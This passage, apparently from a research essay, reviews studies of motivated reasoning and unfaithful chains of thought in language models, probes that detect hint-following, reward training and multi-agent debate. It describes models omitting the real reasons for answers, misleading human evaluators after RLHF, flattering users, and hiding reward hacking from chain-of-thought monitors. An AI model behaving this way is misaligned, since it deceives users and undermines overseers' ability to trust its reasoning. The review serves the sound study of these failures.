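|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (trained only to predict text) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
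| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

Of the two Llama models, the one trained only to predict text rationalised more than the one further trained to follow instructions. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce this behaviour, even without training on human approval. This fits both Nagel's explanation and the idea that models inherit human habits of argument.

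More reasoning did not always help. With a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information, and only two pairs were unfaithful. With a limit of 64,000, it declined much less often, and about 12 of the 4,834 pairs were unfaithful. In the longer chains of thought, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model had sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no. This resembles what Mercier expects of people who reason alone, though the number of unfaithful pairs was tiny.

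An obvious objection is that the models were recalling different facts rather than rationalising. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall a different release date for the same film, and its stated reasoning would then be faithful but based on a wrong fact. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled whether the models leaned towards an answer before or after recalling the facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts without changing its style of argument, so faulty recall could explain many cases.

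It can't explain all of them, because for the models with enough cases to analyse, a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument without the suspicious change of facts, as in the example of the river. Ambiguous questions don't explain much either. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, without seeing how the automatic filter had labelled it, and judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous. Letting models answer "N/A" reduced the rate of unfaithful pairs for four of the five models tested, but GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only to 12.81%.

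Arcuschin and colleagues also studied right answers reached by bad steps. One problem from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that *n* = 1 works, then tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. From that single trial it concluded, correctly, that the equation has no solutions for *n* greater than 1, and it attributed this conclusion to "careful examination of the constraints".

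When the researchers showed Claude the step in a new conversation and asked whether it was obviously invalid, it said yes. People in the selective laziness study also caught errors in their own arguments when the arguments were presented as someone else's. But the researchers gave Claude help that those people didn't have, by pointing to the faulty step and suggesting what might be wrong with it.

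### Reading the activations

If a model settles on an answer before it starts writing, its network may contain some sign of this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such a sign in three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). They used four sets of multiple-choice questions covering academic subjects, algebra, school science and common sense.

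The researchers asked each model every question without a hint, then again with a hint for each option in turn, including the right one. A "sycophancy" hint attributed the option to an expert. A "metadata" hint placed it in a tag marked as the correct choice. The "consistency" hint closely resembled a choice blindness experiment. They wrote the option into the model's own turn as an answer it had already given, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

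They sorted the responses by comparing the answers. Suppose the hint favours B:

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Any option except B | B |
| Resistant | Any option except B | The same as before |
| Aligned | B | B |

"Motivated reasoning" here means only that the model switched to the hinted answer, regardless of how it argued or whether it had a motive. Consistency hints produced the most motivated cases and metadata hints the fewest. Models switched least often on algebra questions, where they could calculate the answer, and most often on common-sense questions. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, switched most often.

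Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are small separate programs that learn to predict something from a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it processes text). They trained the probes on some questions and tested them on others. For the expert and metadata hints, they removed cases in which the chain of thought contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes could not rely on explicit mentions of the hint.

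One set of probes used the activations just before the chain of thought began to predict whether the response would be motivated. They rated a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the narrower task of telling motivated cases from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the whole chain of thought.

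Another set of probes read the activations at the end of the chain of thought. These clearly beat GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and beat it by a smaller margin for Llama. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports similar findings for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, including that probes could predict early in the chain of thought whether the model would follow a hint.

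The comparison with GPT-5-nano puts reading the text at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the hint and some instructions. A larger model might also read the same text better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of more varied behaviour, without a single planted cue. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, it found that tools for inspecting the network's internals gave no advantage over reading the transcript. Probes may work well mainly when researchers already know what they are looking for.

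Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify the option the hint had favoured. At the end of the chain of thought, it did so more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had resisted the hint. In one detailed example, Qwen answered questions on academic subjects with an expert's hint. In one of the network's middle layers, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell nearly to the 25% expected from guessing among four options midway through, and rose to 95% at the end.

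They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer. This is plausible, but the dip in the middle doesn't show that the model had stopped using the hint. The hint stays in the prompt, and the network can use it again at any word. Activations halfway through a chain of thought also mostly represent what the model is writing about at that moment, which makes the hint harder for a probe to detect. The pattern is still evidence against the simplest account of rationalisation, in which the model represents the hinted answer throughout and adjusts each step to lead to it.

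### Did the conclusion come first?

Mirtaheri and Belkin offer early commitment only as a hypothesis, and say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on. The early probes therefore don't establish that the model had already reached its conclusion and that what it wrote afterwards had no effect on it.

A probe could succeed by detecting that the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions, and switches to the hinted option 10% of the time when it knows the answer and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer would score about 77%, well within the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin report. It would predict motivated responses even if the model had not yet settled on an answer.

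Even a conclusion that we can predict may depend on the reasoning a model writes out. We can predict that a competent accountant will add a column of figures correctly, but she still has to add it. Nagel reports that PaLM, a Google model, solved 12.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 43% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", so writing out the steps clearly helped. Mirtaheri and Belkin also cite research on arithmetic in which models either had the answer before they wrote or formed it while writing, depending on the problem.

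The direct way to find out whether a text matters is to change or remove it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* explains that models could often still reach the right answer. Young adds that this varied widely between tasks. So the chain of thought sometimes matters little, but we can't assume this just because a probe succeeds.

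The models tested in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) trusted a source more when its methods sounded rigorous, but paid almost no attention to whether its statistics were possible. All four models that could be tested with reasoning switched both on and off had this flaw in both settings. This is better evidence than a probe can give that something was in place before the reasoning began, because it shows that the reasoning failed to change it. But the flaw was a bad way of weighing evidence rather than a conclusion that needed defending.

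Following a hint may also be sensible. Suppose a model gives its first choice a 50% chance of being right and divides the rest equally among three other options. An expert who is right 80% of the time then recommends one of those three. If the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, then by Bayes' rule the expert's option has a 71% chance of being right and the model's first choice only 18%, so the model should switch. In the experiments the hints did not help identify the right answer, but nothing available to the models showed this.

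The fault is then in the explanation, which leaves out the reason that decided the answer. This omission can do harm, for example when a doctor asks a model to check a colleague's diagnosis. If the model defers to the colleague but presents a purely medical argument, the doctor will think that two opinions agree when there is only one.

Failing to mention a hint is worse with some kinds of hint than with others. Mirtaheri and Belkin put an answer in the model's turn and then asked it to explain its reasoning, which could naturally be read as a request to defend that answer. These consistency hints produced the most cases of motivated reasoning, but a model that argued for the answer may have been doing as it was told. Nagel's question to GPT-4 about how it had arrived at 61 could be read the same way, although GPT-4 abandoned the number.

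Training models on explanations of supplied answers, as STaR does, might encourage them not to mention hints, because STaR deletes the hint from each training example. None of these experiments tested this. They also leave open whether a model that finds good reasons for a hinted answer has inferred the answer from those reasons.

The models that these experiments examined most closely are small. Young found little relation between size and acknowledgement among open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, which is some evidence that larger models also leave hints unmentioned. But he didn't look at activations, and the early signs that Mirtaheri and Belkin found may be weaker or stronger in larger networks. Outsiders can probe a network only if its developer releases the weights, and some developers don't publish the chain of thought either. Arcuschin and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's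 reasoning models for that reason.

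## Rewarding a conclusion, an impression or a correct answer

Copying human reasons does not by itself give a model's reasons the same function. Training by reward could give them a function of their own, because it keeps or removes ways of writing according to their results. That function should depend on what earns the reward. Researchers and developers have rewarded models for reaching a conclusion fixed in advance, for winning a judge's approval, and for giving a correct answer, as checked by a program.

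### How reward changes the reasoning

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, typically repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, which often depends only on the answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that prompt.
4. It adjusts the network so that every word of an above-average response becomes more likely, and every word of a below-average response less likely.

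Step 4 treats words that merely came before the answer the same as words that led to it. Suppose a model writes eight responses, four right ones that score 1 and four wrong ones that score 0. The average is 0.5, so the words in each right response gain half a point and the words in each wrong one lose half a point. If three of the right responses and one of the wrong ones open with "This is an interesting question", that phrase gains a full point, even though it had no effect on the answer.

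In the next batch the phrase may lose a point, and over many batches such luck tends to cancel out. But a phrase that usually accompanies a useful step will keep gaining along with it. Biologists call the genetic equivalent hitchhiking: a gene that does nothing for its carrier spreads because it sits next to a gene that helps. Useless text can also survive because nothing penalises it. The text has no function in either case, since training didn't select it for any effect of its own. A habit in a trained model's chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the training favoured that habit.

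### A fixed conclusion

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to favour particular answers. In one of their five settings, the model received harmful requests, and a second copy of it gave higher scores to responses that complied more fully. In the other four, the model gave advice on a choice and was rewarded for recommending the safer option, the riskier one, the immediate payoff or the larger delayed one. The model wrote a chain of thought each time, but the researchers did not directly reward or penalise that text, except to penalise bad formatting.

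Training ran for ten rounds. In each round the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the program used the best and worst as examples of what to do and what to avoid. At first the model refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after four rounds it gave instructions.

Howe and Carroll then tested the models on new prompts that came with a list of principles (a "constitution") requiring the opposite of what they had learned. For example, the model trained to comply with harmful requests had to consider the user's intent and the potential risks. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often and wrote more reasoning that explained the conflict away. One model argued in its chain of thought that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. In another case the principles favoured long-term benefit, but the model recommended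 the immediate payoff because "I may not even need it in a year".

A model trained to be cautious explained away principles that called for risk, and one trained to take risks did the same with principles that called for caution. The conflict between training and instructions therefore seems to matter more than any harmful content.

Howe and Carroll take their definition of motivated reasoning from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. The reasoner already wants a particular outcome and works towards it, for instance by stressing the reasons for it and playing down those against. This definition is stricter than the one in the hint experiments, where Mirtaheri and Belkin counted any switch to the hinted answer. Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, and these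 ratings matched the model's exactly in 27 cases and were within a point in 46.

The agreement is good, but it doesn't show what the ratings measure. The judge was given the principles, and the share of fully genuine reasoning fell along with obedience to them. A judge that gave high scores to any reasoning that led to a violation would produce much the same curve. The ratings show that strained justifications became more common, but not that the justifications for a given violation became more strained.

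The prompts may also have encouraged the models to justify themselves. In the four advice settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model for the response it believed was correct before it worked through the principles. They also tried instructions to apply the principles rigorously from the start. The models then obeyed more often, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, with about 60 test prompts per setting. They found that motivated reasoning could mislead a smaller model that checked for violations.

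These justifications look very human, but this training can't have selected them for excusing violations. The principles appeared only after training, so no response was rewarded for explaining one away. Training selected the conclusion, and the justifications appeared when new instructions conflicted with it.

The chain of thought could have had a different function in the early rounds. While the model still refused most harmful requests, reasoning that led it to comply would have scored better than reasoning that led to a refusal. Training might then have selected text for its effect on the model's own answer, which would be a kind of persuasion without a listener. But Howe and Carroll believe their tasks can be done without a chain of thought, so the answers may not have depended on it for long.

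### A judge's approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes closer to the conditions that Mercier and Sperber describe. People rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This training reinforces ways of arguing that make a good impression.

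*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes models more convincing without making them right more often. One model, based on Llama 2 7B, answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. A second language model wrote programs. In a pilot study, human evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

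Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program. Accuracy had hardly improved, but the evaluators approved more of the models' work.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
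| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made errors in the arguments harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong option, and the evidence it invented was more believable. The programs also became harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem was easier to follow and passed 58.3%.

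This looked like selection for persuasion at the expense of truth, and researchers often cited it that way. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the program preparing the training examples had cut each story off after about 480 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and to argue for it.

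They then gave both networks the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain that pattern.

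*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates human judges who have no time to check a long article. The second point has some merit, but even a hurried judge can look something up in the story, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary training.

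The corrected experiment fits the argumentative theory rather well. According to Mercier and Sperber, speakers have to stay fairly close to the truth because listeners can evaluate what they say. The model could gain approval by being right when both networks had the story. When most of the story was missing, the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so it could only reward how good the argument sounded. Whether training on approval selects for accuracy or mere persuasiveness seems to depend heavily on how well the judge can check the answer.

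Competent judges may still reward qualities besides accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but also made four kinds of misleading language more common. In answers about politics, weasel words increased by about 9.8%, and paltering (saying true things selectively to mislead) increased by 4.1%.

RLHF also lacks much of what makes human listeners hard to exploit. A listener can object, and the speaker then needs a better reason, but a rater usually just scores a finished response. Listeners also remember who misled them. If Martin invents a closure on line A, Sarah will trust him less the next time, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. Listeners can also stop listening if it keeps leaving them worse off, and Mercier and Sperber think this keeps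 communication honest. A reward model, however, scores whatever it receives, and its standards usually stay fixed while the language model adapts to them.

Once a model is in use, something like a listener's memory does operate. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. But this sanction came after training, and it could affect later models only through what the developers decided to change.

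When users do answer back, models trained on approval don't behave much like speakers selected for winning arguments, who would be expected to find another reason for their first answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although the question contains no information about the problem. The paper suggests that models have learned from human feedback to treat a request to reconsider as a sign of error. This is an inference from behaviour, because the researchers could not examine the models' internals.

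A simple explanation for why a model gives way is that adopting the judge's answer is usually an easier way to win approval than persuading the judge of its own. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which this kind of bias in the preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. A model trained this way will give reasons for the listener's view instead of its own.

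### A correct answer

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 learn mainly from rewards for answers that a program can check, so nobody has to find the chain of thought convincing. If the chain of thought acquires a function from this training, it is to help produce answers that pass the check. This means accuracy, rather than justifying oneself to others, when the check is sound, but it may mean something else when the check is weak. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward for programs was also automatic, and the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests.

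Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being right, using the known answers to the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. Accuracy rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The models' explanations of their answers about the stories were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. Training a model to be right more often apparently does not also make its arguments persuasive. The shortened stories complicate this comparison, though. A model that never received the relevant passage could not explain its answer well, and it may have improved partly by using clues in the wording of the options.

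Other results suggest that text is less guarded when training rewards only the answer than when the text is written for a judge. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of what models disclose after reinforcement learning, summarises several of these results. Models trained on mathematics learn to notice their own mistakes and go back, which a one-sided advocate would avoid doing in public. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks typically described the trick openly in their chains of thought. The chains of thought started to look like cover stories only when training also penalised the models for describing the trick. The models could then learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

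### Habits that outlast their cause

A defender of the inheritance argument can reply that a model may keep the wording and habits of human argument even without the pressure that produced them. Reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on a great deal of human argument, and a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize it for sounding like an advocate.

*Do models say what they learn?* offers some support for this reply. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small chat model, to approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan after writing an analysis. The model wasn't told that the "correct" decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, it followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, hardly more than before training (42.8%), and usually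 only when summarising the application.

In one comparison, the researchers changed only the nationality of a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. When he was Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and praised his stable employment. When he was American, the model wrote that the shortfall suggested financial strain and that he might soon retire because of his age.

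The model gained nothing by hiding the role of nationality in its decisions, because the reward depended only on the decision and the format. A human loan officer who wrote the same analyses would seem to be hiding a prejudice. The study's explanation for the model is that training can hardly reinforce a kind of statement that the model never makes to begin with. Earlier training may have discouraged this chat model from citing nationality. The researchers also tried other secret rules, based on attributes such as age or net income. The model generally cited an attribute more often after training if citing it had tended to go with correct decisions beforehand, and less often if citing it had tended to go with wrong ones. The changes were mostly small.

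It is less clear whether the analyses affected the model's decisions. To test this, the researchers took analyses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the model was mostly following what it had written. But in a follow-up test where it had to decide immediately, without writing anything, most of its decisions were still the same as before.

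These results are compatible if the network has two routes from the application to the decision. It can decide directly from nationality, or it can write a slanted analysis and follow that. The analysis affects the decision when it is present, but the model can also decide without it. Once both routes earn the full reward, training favours neither keeping the analysis nor dropping it. A small penalty for each word would test this, because training should then shorten any text that isn't needed to earn the reward.

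The reply is therefore right about wording, and probably about some habits too. But it doesn't show that the function is inherited, because text that stays only because nothing removes it has no function in its new setting.

The reply is stronger for models that also went through RLHF, as many do, because that training may have selected some habits for their effect on a judge. A later reward for correct answers might leave those habits in place. If only the answers were judged, the habits should be more noticeable there than in the chain of thought. The finding that models often mention a hint in their chain of thought but leave it out of their answer fits this prediction. It is far from proof, since answers are also much shorter and the same network writes both.

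### Taking sides without a reward

A model can produce one-sided reasoning even when nobody has rewarded it for a conclusion. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt each of eight personas, which varied in four political and social attributes. They then gave the models two tasks from studies of people: distinguishing true headlines from misinformation and interpreting numerical evidence. Here "motivated reasoning" means judging evidence in a way that suits the assigned identity.

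Models with personas were up to 9% worse than models without them at telling true headlines from false ones. The effect was much larger for evidence about gun control, which models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. For example, if a model was right 40% of the time when the answer went against its persona's politics, a 90% increase would make it right 76% of the time when the answer suited them. Both figures are the largest found, so the typical effect was smaller.

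People did something similar in the death penalty experiment, where supporters and opponents each found fault with the study that contradicted them. But they already held their opinions and presumably thought they were being fair. A model given a partisan persona may misread the evidence because a partisan would. In that case it is playing the role well, and we need not assume it is protecting anything.

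Psychologists often attribute the human bias to the wish to protect an identity. Mercier and Sperber would attribute much of it to the habit of preparing arguments for other people. A contributor to *Why Motivated Reasoning*, an online discussion, suggests that it is a by-product of how humans and other mammals plan. If the brain searches for thoughts that seem good, it will tend to avoid unpleasant possibilities, even with no one to persuade. The contributor offers this as a personal theory and asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse engages in motivated reasoning, which shows how hard the idea would be to test.

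None of these explanations easily applies to a persona that a model acquired from one line of instructions. The bias more likely comes from text by and about people with those politics, which would contain many examples of how they treat evidence against their views. Dash and colleagues found that prompts designed to reduce the bias were largely ineffective, which might mean that the bias is more than role-play, or only that the persona had a stronger effect than the added instruction. Researchers could test this by having a model interpret the evidence in character, then removing the persona and asking it to check its interpretation. The model should find the mistake if it was only playing a part.

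## Arguments on both sides: debate between models

According to the argumentative theory, one-sided reasons do the most harm when nobody challenges them, which helps explain why people solve the selection task better in groups. If models' rationales are also one-sided, models should reason better when another model objects.

This prediction holds only if the debaters disagree, which requires them to make different mistakes, and if each can judge the others' arguments well enough to accept good ones and resist bad ones. Copies of one model that all give the same answer should gain almost nothing from debate.

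In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and may revise its own, and after a few rounds the most common answer becomes the final one. "Debate" is a loose name for this procedure, since no copy has to defend its answer. Du and colleagues reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning.

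### A test built on the theory

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tested whether debate between models follows the argumentative theory. Pecher hypothesized that debate would improve strong reasoners and harm weak ones, that it would work by the mechanisms Mercier and Sperber describe, and that researchers could use it to compare models.

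In the main experiment, four models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, such as those about swallowing gum. The models were Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters, Nemotron Nano 3 and Qwen3 Coder, with 30 billion each, and Mistral Large, with 675 billion. They were told to point out errors in each other's answers, and each model revised its own answer after reading the critiques. A debate lasted four rounds, and Pecher ran it three times, along with several variations.

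| Version | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full debate | Criticised each other and revised | Scores rose overall and moved closer together |
| Irrelevant critiques | Read critiques of random subjects, then revised | Larger models barely changed, smaller ones got worse |
| Solo revision | Revised without any critiques | Scores stayed almost constant |
| No revision | Read critiques, with instructions to ignore them | Scores mostly stayed constant, but Nemotron's rose |
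| Uniform groups | Debated with three copies of themselves (50 questions) | No gain, and a slight decline for small and medium models |

This is the pattern the theory predicts, but the effect may be small. Pecher shows most scores only in graphs, but gives numbers for ten questions he checked by hand. On those questions, the debaters gave 16 more right answers out of 200 than the models that revised alone (Pecher puts the difference at 18). That includes a lead of two in the first answers, before any debate. In the last round the debaters led by four answers out of 40, two more than at the start. Mistral Large, the strongest model, did slightly worse in debate than alone in every round, although the first hypothesis implies that it should benefit.

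The debaters in Pecher's experiment had more information than the models working alone, so the experiment can't show whether models, like people, are lazy about their own arguments and vigilant about others'. Pecher nevertheless treats the debaters' lead as evidence that they are. The human study of selective laziness didn't have this difference in information, because people judged the same argument both as their own and as someone else's.

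He also compared valid critiques (those that supported the right answer) with invalid ones. His figures imply that the revised answer was right about 90% of the time after a valid critique and 53% after an invalid one. Much of that difference could come from how hard the questions were. On an easy question, the critics and the model they are criticising are both likely to be right, whether or not the model learns anything from the critiques.

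Critics could also reveal the answer. Nemotron first answered that you should watch out for vampires during the full moon. Two of its three critics said the correct option was that vampires aren't real, and Nemotron switched to it. It may have followed their reasoning or gone along with the majority.

Pecher's controls don't separate these possibilities. The irrelevant critiques show that extra text isn't enough, and solo revision shows that a second look isn't enough, although a model revising alone also uses much less computation than a group of four. Neither control rules out copying, because a model in a mixed group can improve by adopting a better model's answer, which a model grouped with copies of itself can't do. A stronger test would show each model the others' answers without their arguments, as Claidière and colleagues did with students who could look at their neighbours' work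 but not discuss it. Pecher could also have reported how well the four models would have done by voting on their first answers.

Copying may also explain Pecher's most striking results. He had eight fixed critics question one model at a time. Gemma 3 4B rose from 50.7% to 78.3% in three rounds, overtaking the much larger Gemma 3 27B, which rose only from 72.3% to 74.0%. Pecher concludes that the smaller model is better at correcting itself. But its critics included models more than a hundred times its size, so a model that simply deferred to them would also have scored well. Repeating the test with critics that argue for wrong answers would show whether a model was using good judgement or deferring.

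The debaters often seem to have deferred to one another. Models that had started with the right answer frequently switched to the answer of a wrong majority. Qwen3 Coder sometimes persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was a Qwen model, although the debate record clearly showed otherwise. Pecher did no significance tests and describes his findings as suggestive, which seems right.

### Debate against a simple vote

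Taking the most common answer from several copies of a model improves accuracy even without debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much debate adds. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, either voting immediately or debating for two, three or five rounds first. The table gives average accuracy, using whichever form of debate did best for each model.

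| Model | One copy | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting won with five answers per question, while even a two-round debate needed 15. For Qwen, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate 76%. On the other six tests the two were practically equal (73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate), so the extra answers in debate brought almost no improvement.

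Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which a debater's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Hearing an answer adds one to its weight. Suppose a debater gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears five answers from copies that are also right 60% of the time. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6 and the debater is still right 60% of the time. A lucky round might raise this to 73% and an unlucky one might lower it to 47%, but the expected value stays at 60%, which is the property that defines a martingale.

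The proof assumes that debaters count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Mercier and Sperber would also expect no benefit from a debate between such listeners. The more damaging evidence comes from real debaters, whose average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round even though they could read each other's responses. If they were judging the reasons, they weren't doing it well enough to favour correct answers.

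*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with work by Hu and colleagues, who start from different assumptions. They treat debate as a way for models to infer the concept behind a question, and prove that under some conditions it beats a majority vote. Finding out whether those conditions hold for a given group of models requires experiments.

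Debate can undermine the vote that follows it. Voting corrects errors only if the voters make them independently, so that the other copies outvote one copy's mistake. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three debaters improved little on a vote over their first answers, and they became much more likely to be right or wrong together. The most consistent effect of debate was more agreement on wrong answers.

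In a broader comparison, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. No method beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, Du and colleagues' method scored lower than a chain of thought on six benchmarks, the same on one, and higher on two, both in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues write that it lost on all nine, which doesn't match their scores. Voting over several chains of thought usually did best.

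The comparison is partly unfair to Du and colleagues, because their method doesn't ask the debaters to reason step by step. When Zhang and colleagues added that instruction, the debates improved. They also found a problem that better prompts may not fix. Some methods corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, while the more cautious methods did little of either.

One of their transcripts shows a debate going badly. Three copies of a model had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched to the other word. They still disagreed, and none of them had defended its answer, which some myside bias would have helped them do.

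None of this tests debate where argument should help most. A vote strengthens whatever answer is already most common. If five copies are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to 32%. On the selection task, a vote would almost always pick the wrong cards, but discussion still helps many groups find the right ones. On most of the tests comparing debate with voting, the models' usual answer was right. A fairer test of the theory would use problems that the models usually get wrong but whose answers can be proved.

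An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that debaters sometimes reach the right answer to such problems but fail to keep it. They changed the procedure so that any copy that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. In one version, accuracy on formal logic questions rose from 50% to 68%. Some of the right answers were surely lucky guesses, though, and the procedure requires knowing the answers in advance. When Choi and colleagues instead nudged the copies towards the majority's answer, debate improved but still didn't beat the plain vote on average.

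### Two voices or two points of view

One objection to these experiments is that copies of one model all have the same point of view. They learned from the same text in the same way, so they are likely to share misconceptions and be convinced by the same bad arguments. Models from different companies may not be much better, since they learn from overlapping collections of human writing.

Giving the copies different roles doesn't solve this. A role may change what a copy pays attention to, but it doesn't give the copy new knowledge. Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. On school mathematics, voting still beat the best debate, 93.7% to 89.0%. On medical questions, with roles that included a doctor and a psychologist, debate came out slightly ahead, 84.2% to 82.4%.

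Zhang and colleagues tried mixing two models instead. For each response in a debate, they chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model from Meta. The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks for four debate methods.

| Debate method | Only GPT-4o-mini | Only Llama 3.1 70B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
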